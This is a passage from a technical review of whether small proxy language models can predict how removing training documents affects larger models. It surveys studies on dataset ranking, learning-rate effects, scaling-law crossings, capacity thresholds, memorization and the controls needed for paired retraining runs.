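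The part of the study most like a removal experiment uses image classifiers. The researchers picked four test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and retrained classifiers after removing up to 10% of the training pictures. They chose which pictures to remove at random, by their influence on the test photograph, or by their similarity to it. In other runs, they removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the pictures in the test photograph's class. The small classifier had 0.7 million parameters and the large one 45 million, and the researchers averaged eight runs of each for every training set. They measured the margin, or how strongly a classifier favoured the correct label. Across the removals, the small and large classifiers' margins fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

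This is direct evidence that removals can rank in the same order at two model sizes, but it covers only four photographs, and some of the removals were drastic. The attribution tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had similar results. Small classifiers' scores became much worse only when the classifiers were more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest.

### Choosing the better of two datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a data team would choose the wrong one of two plausible candidates, which a high correlation across ten very different sets does not show. The researchers trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 datasets and three random seeds. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the second and third runs early at every size below 1 billion. The datasets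 include well-known public collections, mixtures of two collections, and versions with stricter or looser quality filters.

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the dataset whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the same dataset wins when small models are used instead, and guessing would score 50%. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the compute of the largest ones, reached about 80%, with the wrong dataset winning in about 60 pairs.

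Decision accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on the small models, but the amount needed varied widely between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs gave consistently useful predictions with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models did noticeably better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the spread of scores between datasets and to seed noise, which at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets. A test can separate two datasets only if their scores differ by more than the noise.

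Scoring the small models by the probability they give to the correct answer often improved the predictions. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, this measure predicted more than 80% of the winners with 0.01% of the target's compute. On the programming tests, scoring the small models by accuracy had predicted the winners at close to the rate of guessing. On two mathematics tests, scoring the small models by probability helped only when the researchers scored the large models that way too. There, the small models could predict which dataset would make a correct solution more probable in the large model, but not which would lead it to solve more problems.

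Near the target size, accuracy also usually became a better guide than probability. One possible reason is that training on a wide range of text about a subject makes all plausible answers more probable, including the wrong ones. In a removal experiment, a drop in the probability of the correct answer could likewise mean only that the model has become less familiar with the subject's vocabulary. Comparing that probability with those of the wrong answers helps distinguish this from a loss of knowledge.

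Ranking datasets at a single small size cannot show whether one dataset will overtake another at a larger size. Fitting a curve to several small sizes could show this in principle, but none of the eight ways that Magnusson and colleagues tried gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute. The 80% figure implies that most pairs of datasets keep the same order between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Still, the curves they observed crossed often, and seed noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

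### Learning rates that reverse the order

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size, which is common practice. Wang and colleagues object that each dataset has its own best settings, and that a developer will tune the settings to whichever dataset it chooses. They therefore think a small experiment should identify the dataset that does best in the large model after tuning. By this standard, even the rankings of the 1-billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* could partly reflect the settings.

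Their main example is the pair of web datasets whose ranking reversed after a slight increase in the learning rate. The original dataset gave better results at the lower rate and the more strictly filtered version at the higher one, both on loss and on average score across five benchmarks. Either rate would have been a reasonable choice.

The learning rate can put training sets in the wrong order for larger models too. Wang and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures of web text that a simple language model had rated as more or less like Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture in which 70% of the text was higher-rated looked best, but after tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 nats higher than that of an even mixture. Learning rates below 0.001 gave the correct order.

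A single training step is enough to show how such reversals can arise. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the loss on the test text, H the curvature of the test loss, and η the learning rate. The step moves the parameters by −ηg, and the test loss changes by approximately

Δℓ ≈ −η · g_valᵀ g + (η²/2) · gᵀ H g

The product g_valᵀ g in the first term is the alignment between the two gradients. It is large when the changes that improve the model on the training data also improve it on the test text. The second term corrects for curvature, since a long step can overshoot the point where the test loss stops falling. The first term grows in proportion to the learning rate, but the second grows with its square, so the dataset with the better alignment ranks higher at a low learning rate, while curvature can determine the order at a high one.

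Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, and dataset B has 0.9 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.0095 and a step on B by 0.0088, so A looks better. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reductions are 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B, so B does. The order changes at a learning rate of 2 × (1.0 − 0.9) ÷ (10 − 4), or about 0.033.

Gradients change over the thousands of steps in real training, so this calculation gives only an intuition. Wang and colleagues tested it by adding up the alignment over the first 2,000 steps for models of 125 million and 774 million parameters. Across datasets, the sums for the two sizes correlated above 0.98 at low learning rates and above 0.8 at standard ones. Alignment therefore ranks datasets similarly at both sizes, and most of the disagreement in the final losses comes from other effects, which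 a high learning rate amplifies.

Their remedy is to train the proxies at a very low learning rate, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. A standard rate for a 125-million-parameter model is 3 × 10⁻⁴. They tested this on 23 datasets, using proxies from three model families and larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the proxies and a tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and rose above 0.92 for all three families at rates below 10⁻⁴. The low rate also raised the correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to more than 0.95. The paper's introduction gives the rate for this last comparison as 10⁻⁵ and the chart's caption gives 10⁻⁶, but both are within the recommended range.

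These correlations imply approximate decision accuracies if the losses are roughly normally distributed. A rank correlation of 0.75 then means that about 78% of pairs are in the correct order, close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues found. A correlation of 0.95 means about 90% are, so even the improved method would misorder about 25 of the 253 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and trains for long enough at a low enough learning rate, its losses rank two datasets in the same order as the best losses an infinitely wide network could reach. The proof does not extend to language models, whose other layers also learn.

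Low learning rates work better for choosing a dataset than for a removal experiment. Models learn so slowly at these rates that Wang and colleagues consider them impractical for complete training. They argue that the ranking is reliable because it mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text. But a model that has barely begun to learn cannot show which abilities a fully trained one would lack, and the size of its removal gap is a poor guide to the gap after normal training. Researchers who want to know about lost abilities can instead repeat the comparison at two or three ordinary learning rates and discount any ranking that changes between them.

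### Orders that change with scale

Better settings cannot prevent a reversal if the best dataset for a small model really is different from the best one for a large model. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked for such changes in more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on 23 versions of text from Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages. Fourteen versions came from filters, for example against duplicates or offensive content, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten. For each version, they fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

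L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The coefficients A and B scale the extra loss from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

The ranking of two datasets can reverse as training gets longer if one has a smaller coefficient and the other a larger exponent. Suppose the extra loss from limited data is 100/D^0.20 for dataset A and 400/D^0.26 for dataset B, where D is the number of training tokens, and the datasets are otherwise equal. A is better at a billion tokens, with an extra loss of 1.58 nats against 1.83, but B is better at a trillion, with 0.30 against 0.40. The curves cross at about 10 billion tokens, so an experiment that stopped at a billion would favour the wrong dataset for runs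 well beyond 10 billion.

Ardalani and colleagues report frequent crossings of this kind. In their fits, datasets with larger exponents nearly always have larger coefficients too, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. These datasets start out worse but improve faster, which makes the curves cross. Some of the correlation may come from the fitting itself, because a slightly steeper curve needs a larger coefficient to pass through the same points. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, the largest values in the study, would take about 10²² operations, but the researchers extend the curves to 10²⁷. Crossings in that range are forecasts, which are a good reason to distrust a small model's ranking but don't establish the correct ranking at the frontier.

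The best dataset also depended on whether model size, training text or compute was limited. At the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the fitted formulas give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the data. Comparisons at a fixed ratio, such as the 20 tokens per parameter that Khaddaj and colleagues used or the 100 that Magnusson and colleagues used, can therefore favour some datasets over others.

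Mohri observed a reversal in trained models, with unfiltered text going from the worst training set to the best as total compute increased. The experiments used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filters that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on the whole sample and on each filtered version, with longer runs repeating the same text. At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than every filtered version after enough training, and this happened sooner in larger models.

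Mohri explains this by capacity, using a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks but has room for only r components. If σ_j² is the error that learning component j would remove, with the largest first, the lowest error that the model can reach is

lowest error = (σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …) + noise

The model learns the r most valuable components and misses the rest. Poor text adds components that compete for the same limited space. Once the model has room for all of them, the poor text does no harm, and anything useful in it helps.

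Experiments with artificial junk, made by putting the words of documents in random order, fit this account. Adding these documents made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With enough training, the same additions lowered the 330-million-parameter model's loss, except for the largest addition, which was eight times the size of the original sample and had not yet done so.

Limited capacity can also shrink the removal gap in a small model. Removing documents from its training data may free capacity to learn other things, including other parts of the capability being tested, which offsets some of the harm. A large model with spare capacity benefits less. Two removal sets that free different amounts of capacity could therefore rank in a different order in small and large models, even if the documents in each set are equally useful to both models.

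The reversal in these experiments depends on a shortage of text. The strictest filter leaves only about 14 million tokens, so models train on the same documents repeatedly. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri estimates that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on the output of one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. Filtering for quality should therefore still be worthwhile at today's frontier, though the best strictness may well differ from the one that works best for small models.

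### From whole datasets to a few thousand documents

Suppose a removal set has 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and contains most of the training data's information about one laboratory technique. These documents would make up about one in 3,000 of the 15 billion tokens on which Khaddaj and colleagues trained their largest models. Training sets with and without them would be far more alike than Wikipedia and a collection of books.

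A simple calculation shows why this makes agreement on the order harder to achieve. Imagine that each training set's loss has one part that is the same at both model sizes and another that is specific to each size. Across training sets, the shared part has a standard deviation of s and the specific parts have a standard deviation of d. The correlation between the small and large models' losses is then

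r = s² / (s² + d²)

With very different training sets, s might be 0.5 nats and d 0.05, which gives a correlation of 0.99. If the losses follow a normal distribution, more than 95% of pairs are then in the same order at both sizes. If the training sets differ much less, so that s is also 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.5 and only two thirds of pairs keep their order, even though the small models are as accurate as before. In practice d would shrink too, because nearly identical training sets should have similar effects at each size, but the part of d that comes from seed noise would not.

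Researchers can make the differences larger by testing the capability itself. Removing the 5,000 documents may hardly change the loss on general web text but greatly increase it on questions about the technique. However, most of the evidence for agreement comes from broad tests, where a training set's general resemblance to the test text may determine its rank. Performance on a narrow skill also depends on how much a model learns from a few examples and how much it can work out from the remaining text, and both can change with size. Agreement varies even among ordinary benchmarks, and is weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA. If the small model cannot learn the skill at all, the gap is near zero for every removal set, so the small model gives no ranking to compare with the large model's.

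Some of the datasets in these studies were made by removing part of a larger one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on a public collection called Dolma and on versions that each lacked one part of it: the computer code, the code and mathematics, the Reddit discussions, or the examples of instructions and answers. Wang and colleagues removed sources such as Wikipedia articles, medical papers and code, one at a time, from another collection, the Pile. These removals are much larger than a few thousand documents, and the headline figures combine them with many easier comparisons. Only four of the 300 pairs of datasets in *DataDecide* compare the full Dolma with a version that lacks one of these parts. Getting all four wrong instead of right would lower the overall decision accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

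A better test would compare only removal sets of similar size from the same training data, and would test the models trained without each set on the capability that set is supposed to teach. The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closest to this design, since each of its training sets is the same collection with different pictures missing. For language models, researchers could start with the released datasets and models from *DataDecide* and train only the versions with documents removed.

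## Capabilities that only the larger model learns from the same documents

Besides ranking removal sets in the wrong order, a small model can miss the effect of a removal entirely. If it doesn't learn a capability from the full training data, its removal gap is zero, even for documents without which a larger model would lack that capability. The zero then looks like evidence that the documents are unimportant, although the experiment could not have detected their effect.

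A proxy may lack a capability because its training was too short, or because it is too small to learn it however long it trains. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for loss that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 and Ardalani and colleagues later used for their datasets, has a term for each cause. With unlimited training text, the term for training data, B/D^β, disappears, but the term for model size, A/N^α, remains. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) conclude that a small model at that point still misses the rare and complex tasks.

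### Features ranked by frequency and importance

Huang and colleagues start with a simplified network that they can analyse exactly. It trains on a mixture of prediction tasks, and task k supplies a share π_k of the examples. The correct output for each task depends on several features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. Representing feature j of task k reduces the network's error on that task by λ_kj, the feature's importance. All tasks share one internal layer of width N, which can represent only N features.

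The utility of a feature is its frequency times its importance:

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

As in Mohri's linear model, the loss is lowest when the limited space is used for whatever reduces the error most. Here, that means the N features with the highest utilities, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose a common task supplies 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and the features of each have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the examples. The common task's first four features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.0575, and the rare task's first two have 0.08 and 0.02. A network of width 3 learns the common task's first three features and nothing of the rare task. A network of width 4 also learns the rare task's most important feature, because its utility of 0.08 is higher than the 0.0575 of the common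 task's fourth feature.

If researchers remove every example of the rare task and retrain, the width-3 network keeps the same three features, so its removal gap is zero. The width-4 network replaces the rare task's first feature with the common task's fourth. Its error on the rare task rises by 1, the full importance of the lost feature. The rare task's second feature ranks eighth overall, so the gap stays at 1 until width 8, where it rises to 1.25.

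The width-3 network would also have shown a removal gap if the rare task had supplied just over 10% of the examples instead of 8%. The rare task's main feature would then have outranked the common task's third feature. A proxy model can therefore miss an effect because the model is slightly too small or because the relevant documents are slightly too rare.

Huang and colleagues trained such networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses matched the predictions closely. They also extended training for six networks from 100,000 steps to a million. Tasks that a network had not learned by step 100,000 did not improve, so more training would not have turned these networks into useful proxies.

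### How a small model loses what it learns about a rare task

The ranking describes where training ends. To explain how a small network gets there, Huang and colleagues consider a single neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle by which the neuron has turned from the common task's feature towards the rare task's. If a rare example turns it to a small angle θ₀, and G steps on the common task follow, the angle shrinks to about

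θ_G ≈ θ₀ × (1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the turn is left after 10 steps, but only 13% after 100. When the next rare example arrives, the neuron has to start almost from the beginning. With two neurons, each can specialize in one task. In a simulation where the rare task supplied 10% of the examples, the second neuron learned it almost perfectly.

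Common tasks interfere less with rare ones in a wide network because training on common tasks changes the parameters only to the extent that errors remain on those tasks. The maximum change is proportional to the square root of the remaining common-task error, so reducing that error to a hundredth reduces the maximum to a tenth. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, it can retain what it learns from one rare example until the next.

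To separate this effect from frequency, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept most of it and improved from batch to batch, even though both had seen the rare task equally often.

### Invented tasks in ordinary pretraining text

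Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models of about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens from Dolma. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the training data so that they would know exactly how often each task occurred. Both tasks use 100 tokens chosen at random, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the sequence "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze", and a different third word would mean that it does not. In the addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, starting again from 0 after 99. The researchers trained the models on half of each task's 10,000 possible examples and tested them on the other half, which a model can get right only by working out the hidden values.

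The frequencies ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. In the comparison runs, a batch held about 4.2 million tokens. At one example per batch, a full run of 50,000 batches shows the model each of the 5,000 training examples about ten times.

At 10 to 100 examples per batch, size mainly affected how fast models learned. Models of every size that had reached the same loss on general text also had about the same loss on the comparison task, so even a small model would have been a reasonable proxy for a larger one. At one example per batch, the small models followed the same path as the larger ones at first, then levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. A comparison early in training would not have shown this difference. Matching models by their loss on general text is therefore of limited use, because two models with the same loss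 can differ in how much of a rare task they have learned.

The spacing of the examples mattered here too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left the models with a higher task loss than inserting one in every batch. To look for the interference directly, the researchers compared each batch's gradient with the direction that would improve the comparison task, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was about 0.08 on batches that contained the task, and almost none of it came from ordinary text. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text alone produced an average similarity of 0.10, which varied widely between batches for reasons unrelated to learning the task.

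The small models probably did not fail for lack of training, because even the second-smallest was trained on 210 billion tokens, more than 7,000 per parameter. However, all the models used the same initial learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The tasks are also much more uniform than anything in natural text.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a similar difference between model sizes without adding anything to the training data. They tested saved versions of four OLMo 2 models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The 32-billion-parameter model began to answer based on the countries' areas after about 400 billion tokens of training and the 13-billion one after about a trillion, while the 1-billion and 7-billion models never did. A 7-billion-parameter proxy,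 though far larger than those in most removal studies, would therefore have been too small to show which documents teach this comparison.

The smaller models relied on shortcuts rather than answering at random. Early in training, they briefly tended to choose the country that the training text mentioned more often. Later they mostly chose whichever country came first or last in the question. Choosing the more frequently mentioned country often gives the right answer, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. A proxy model can therefore score above chance without having the capability, and removing documents can lower its score just by changing which countries the text mentions most.

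### Abrupt thresholds in learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models can also go from learning almost no facts to learning most of them over a narrow range of sizes. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. When the biographies' share of the data was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then quickly rose above 60%. When model size was fixed, there was also a threshold for the biographies' share. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

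Longer training barely helped below the threshold. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, a fifth of them from biographies. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy remained near zero.

Their explanation is again competition for limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the total loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Using the same capacity for web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows. A fact becomes worth storing once the benefit from web text falls below the benefit from the fact. If M is the model's capacity and its loss on web text falls in proportion to 1/M^α, the benefit of one more unit of capacity falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). The lowest frequency at which the model learns a fact therefore follows

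f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 in their experiments. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The researchers also tested public models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on real facts, estimating each fact's frequency from Wikipedia page views, and these models generally followed a power law too.

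Because the threshold f_min is a share of the training data, a larger model's advantage depends on what its additional text contains. Suppose a target has ten times the parameters of its proxy and trains on ten times as much text. If the additional text contains no new relevant documents, their share falls to a tenth and the threshold falls to a fourteenth, so the ratio of share to threshold is only 1.4 times the proxy's. If the additional text contains relevant documents in the same proportion as the proxy's text, the ratio is 14 times the proxy's.

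The threshold appeared in the models' loss on the biographies as well as in their accuracy, so the usual remedy of scoring weak models by probability may not give a useful signal below the threshold either. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may predict little or nothing about a larger model's.

Removing data can make a small model learn more. When a 410-million-parameter model was learning almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, the researchers discarded some of them and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies still made up the same share of the training data. Keeping between 25% and 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to between 24% and 40%, because each one now appeared often enough to be learned. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. Replacing removed documents with repeats of other documents on the same subject could also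 produce a negative removal gap.

Real facts vary much more in frequency and difficulty than these biographies do. Each fact can have its own threshold, so an average over many facts may rise smoothly with model size even when a model learns each one abruptly.

### Memorized passages

Memorization research can show which individual passages only the larger model retains. Larger models memorize more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if a model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed about 40% of the sampled passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained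 on different text, completed about 6%, so most of the 40% came from training on that particular data.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found that the share of memorized passages grows with model size in all six model families they studied, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models also memorized rarer material, and more ordinary prose relative to code and other highly structured text. But the share differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, so a proxy from another family can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a model has memorized.

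Differences in learning rate can hide the effect of size. In *TRAP* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained at a tenth of the learning rate appeared to memorize less than a 70-million-parameter model. With the settings held fixed, size mostly affected how fast the models memorized.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether small models can be used to predict which passages a large one will memorize. They studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order, and their target was the model with 12 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

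| Proxy parameters | Proxy's memorized passages that the target also memorized | Target's memorized passages that the proxy also memorized |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The larger model memorizes nearly every passage that a small model memorizes, but the smallest model missed four fifths of the passages the larger one memorized, and even a model more than half its size missed a fifth. A document that clearly affects a small model is therefore a good candidate for affecting the larger one, but a document with no effect on the small model may still affect the larger one.

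An early checkpoint of the target model missed much of what the model would eventually memorize. After about 16% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the early passages that it would reproduce at the end. After 86%, it had memorized 92% of them. The fully trained 1-billion-parameter model reached about the same coverage as the 16% checkpoint with roughly half the compute, although the two figures come from different sets of passages. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), such forecasts are harder for larger models partly because these models have low loss on much of the training data, so the passages they memorize stand out less.

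A larger model's average memorization is easier to predict than its memorization of individual passages, so a smaller proxy may show roughly how much the larger model memorizes without identifying which passages. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), changes in memorization during the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well. The 70-million and 160-million models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable.

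A model can also reproduce a passage without depending on that passage being in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, examined passages that the usual criterion counts as memorized by the largest OPT and Llama models they tested. Between 55% and 90% of these passages had endings so common that the models also gave them a high probability after unrelated text. To check their metric, the researchers removed 50 passages from a small training set, one at a time, and retrained a 124-million-parameter model each time. The metric had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual effect of removal. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) showed that models can also learn from other documents how to complete a passage. Counts of memorized passages therefore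 overstate how many would have a removal gap.

### Faster memorization and weaker generalization

A larger model does not always learn more from the same documents. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Pythia and OLMo 2 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on ordinary text with added facts about eight invented things. The text never named the categories these things belonged to, but a model could infer them from the properties their members shared. The text mentioned one further property for only one member of a category. The researchers measured whether the models extended this property to the other member more readily than they extended properties from other categories.

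Larger Pythia models memorized the stated facts faster, but they were slower to generalize correctly in the first 1,000 steps. In both families, larger models still had a weaker tendency to generalize within categories near the end of the 5,000 steps that included the facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly store each fact separately and so benefits less from learning the categories. This is plausible for eight things that appear in every batch, but it may not hold for Huang and colleagues' comparison task, where models had to learn from thousands of rarely repeated examples.

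When the researchers left out the shared properties, a 160-million-parameter and a 1-billion-parameter model no longer favoured members of the same category. They did not repeat this with the larger models, but a model that generalizes less with the full data has less to lose. So on this kind of test, removal may well have a smaller effect as models get larger, even while its effect on recall of the stated facts grows.

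### The same removal with different thresholds

If a larger model can learn from fewer documents, a small proxy model can either overstate or understate what the larger model would lose when data is removed. Suppose the small model needs 100 relevant documents to learn a capability and the large one needs 10, with the rest of the training data the same for both. The effect of a removal on each model then depends on how many relevant documents there were and how many are left.

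| Relevant documents | Removed | Left | Small model, needs 100 | Large model, needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40 | 110 | Keeps the capability | Keeps the capability |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | Loses it | Keeps it |
| 150 | 145 | 5 | Loses it | Loses it |
| 60 | 55 | 5 | Never had it | Loses it |

In the second row, removing 100 of the 150 documents eliminates the capability only in the small model. A developer who used the small model as a proxy would wrongly conclude that the large model had lost it too. In the last row, the proxy's removal gap is zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the documents do not matter. With 150 relevant documents, the developer would draw the wrong conclusion about the large model after removing anywhere from 51 to 140 of them.

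Real capabilities rarely depend on an exact number of equally useful documents, but researchers can still look for a threshold by removing different fractions of the relevant documents. If the proxy loses the capability when half of them are removed, it needs more than half to learn it, but a larger model may need far fewer. A filter that misses a few percent of the documents can then look completely effective in the proxy but leave the capability in the larger model.

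### Testing the unfiltered proxy first

Before removing anything, researchers should test whether a proxy trained on the full data has the capability. It has to score clearly above chance and above what a shortcut would achieve. For country comparisons, the test should include many pairs in which the smaller country gets more mentions, and ask about each pair in both orders. Before training a proxy, researchers can estimate roughly how large it must be by testing public models of several sizes, as Chan and colleagues did with OLMo 2.

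If the proxy fails, a more finely graded score may still work, as it did for the models that were at chance on HellaSwag. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), 1-billion-parameter models produced too few exact copies of passages for a stable comparison of two training methods. The researchers measured partial overlap with the original text instead, and the differences between the methods matched those in 3-billion-parameter models. A loss can also work if it tracks the capability. The probability of correct answers should rise relative to that of wrong ones as models get larger or see more relevant documents, and the change should be well above seed noise. To check this, at least one model in the comparison has to be large enough to have the capability.

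If the loss is flat too, the researchers need a larger proxy or a higher share of relevant documents. Chan and colleagues raised the share for models of 163 million parameters, which did not learn to compare countries from natural text alone. The models still did not learn when direct examples of the comparison made up 0.01% of the training data, but they did at 0.1%, and they went through the same stages of learning as the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. An experiment on enriched data can show which documents can teach a capability, but not whether the target model learns it from them at their natural frequency. If the researchers can neither enlarge the proxy nor enrich the data, they should report that they could not test the removal set with this proxy, not that the documents have no effect.

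## Running the paired training runs: controls, random variation and short runs

Once a proxy trained on the full data clearly has the capability, researchers can remove the chosen documents and train again. The new model's score will differ from the old one's whatever they removed, because of seed noise. How much of the difference they can attribute to the missing documents depends on what they compare the new model with and how many times they repeat the training.

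### Full data, filtered data and random removal

The basic experiment has three kinds of run. One trains on all the data, one leaves out the removal set, and one leaves out an equal amount of text chosen at random. Model size, training settings and the number of training tokens stay the same in all three.

Deleting the removal set shortens the training run, so the model may do worse simply because it trained less. If the training data has 15 billion tokens and the removal set 300 million, the run is 2% shorter. To keep the number of tokens equal, researchers can replace the deleted text with unused text from the same sources, after applying the removal filter to it so that it doesn't reintroduce the capability. If the random-removal run gets the same replacement text, the two reduced datasets differ only in which 300 million tokens are missing. The experiments with invented biographies suggest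 that repeating the remaining documents instead can hide part of the loss.

Suppose removing a set lowers a model's score on chemistry questions from 61% to 49%, while a model trained with random text removed instead scores 60%. About one point of the 12-point drop would then have occurred whatever text was removed. If the removal set consists of chemistry papers, a second control trained without scientific papers on other subjects can show whether the drop comes from losing the chemistry or just the scientific prose.

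In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, eight for each of four conditions. In three conditions they replaced one row of one early training batch, using a different passage in each, and in the fourth they changed nothing. At the end of training, the loss on a passage absent from the training data differed by 0.052 nats between one altered condition and the unaltered one. The difference was in the same direction for all eight seeds. Someone who compared only those two conditions might have attributed it to the inserted passage, but it came from a drift common to the altered runs. Speck and Shepard controlled for this drift by comparing altered runs with each other.

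The test also needs control questions that the removal should not affect. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) replaced documents relevant to certain facts and left all the others in their original order. Accuracy fell on those facts but hardly changed on the rest, so the replacement is unlikely to have damaged the model in general.

### Comparing with a retrained model

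Researchers often already have a model trained on the full data. Using it as the baseline saves money, but is a mistake if they also used it to choose the test questions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples and picked 50 facts that it had learned to state correctly. They then repeated the fine-tuning eight times on the same data with new seeds. Although no data had been removed, the retrained models stated only 80% to 92% of the facts correctly, with an average of 86%.

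The other 14% are mostly facts that the first model got right partly by luck. Yu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing only facts that the model already answered correctly halfway through training. When they removed all 11,522 examples annotated as stating one of the facts, accuracy fell only 9 points below that of the retrained controls. The drop would have appeared to be about 23 points if they had compared it with the original model's perfect score.

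The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a larger drop than this one. Removing the same number of examples, chosen with the best attribution method, lowered accuracy by 46 points. Some of those examples taught the model what kind of answer a question calls for, and accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell, by 14 points. On unrelated types of facts, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points. These are fine-tuning results, so the 9-point drop is weak evidence of how much a pretrained model depends on documents that state a fact. But the bias from reusing the original model can arise in any kind of training.

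Random variation can arise even without a new seed. Nadkarni and colleagues picked questions that OLMo 2 models had first answered correctly at a certain point in pretraining, so the original accuracy was 100%. They then repeated the stretch of training just before that point, from the same starting state and with the same data in the same order. The repeated runs averaged 78% to 90%, depending on the test. The researchers attribute the variation to spreading training across many processors, which can produce slightly different results each time.

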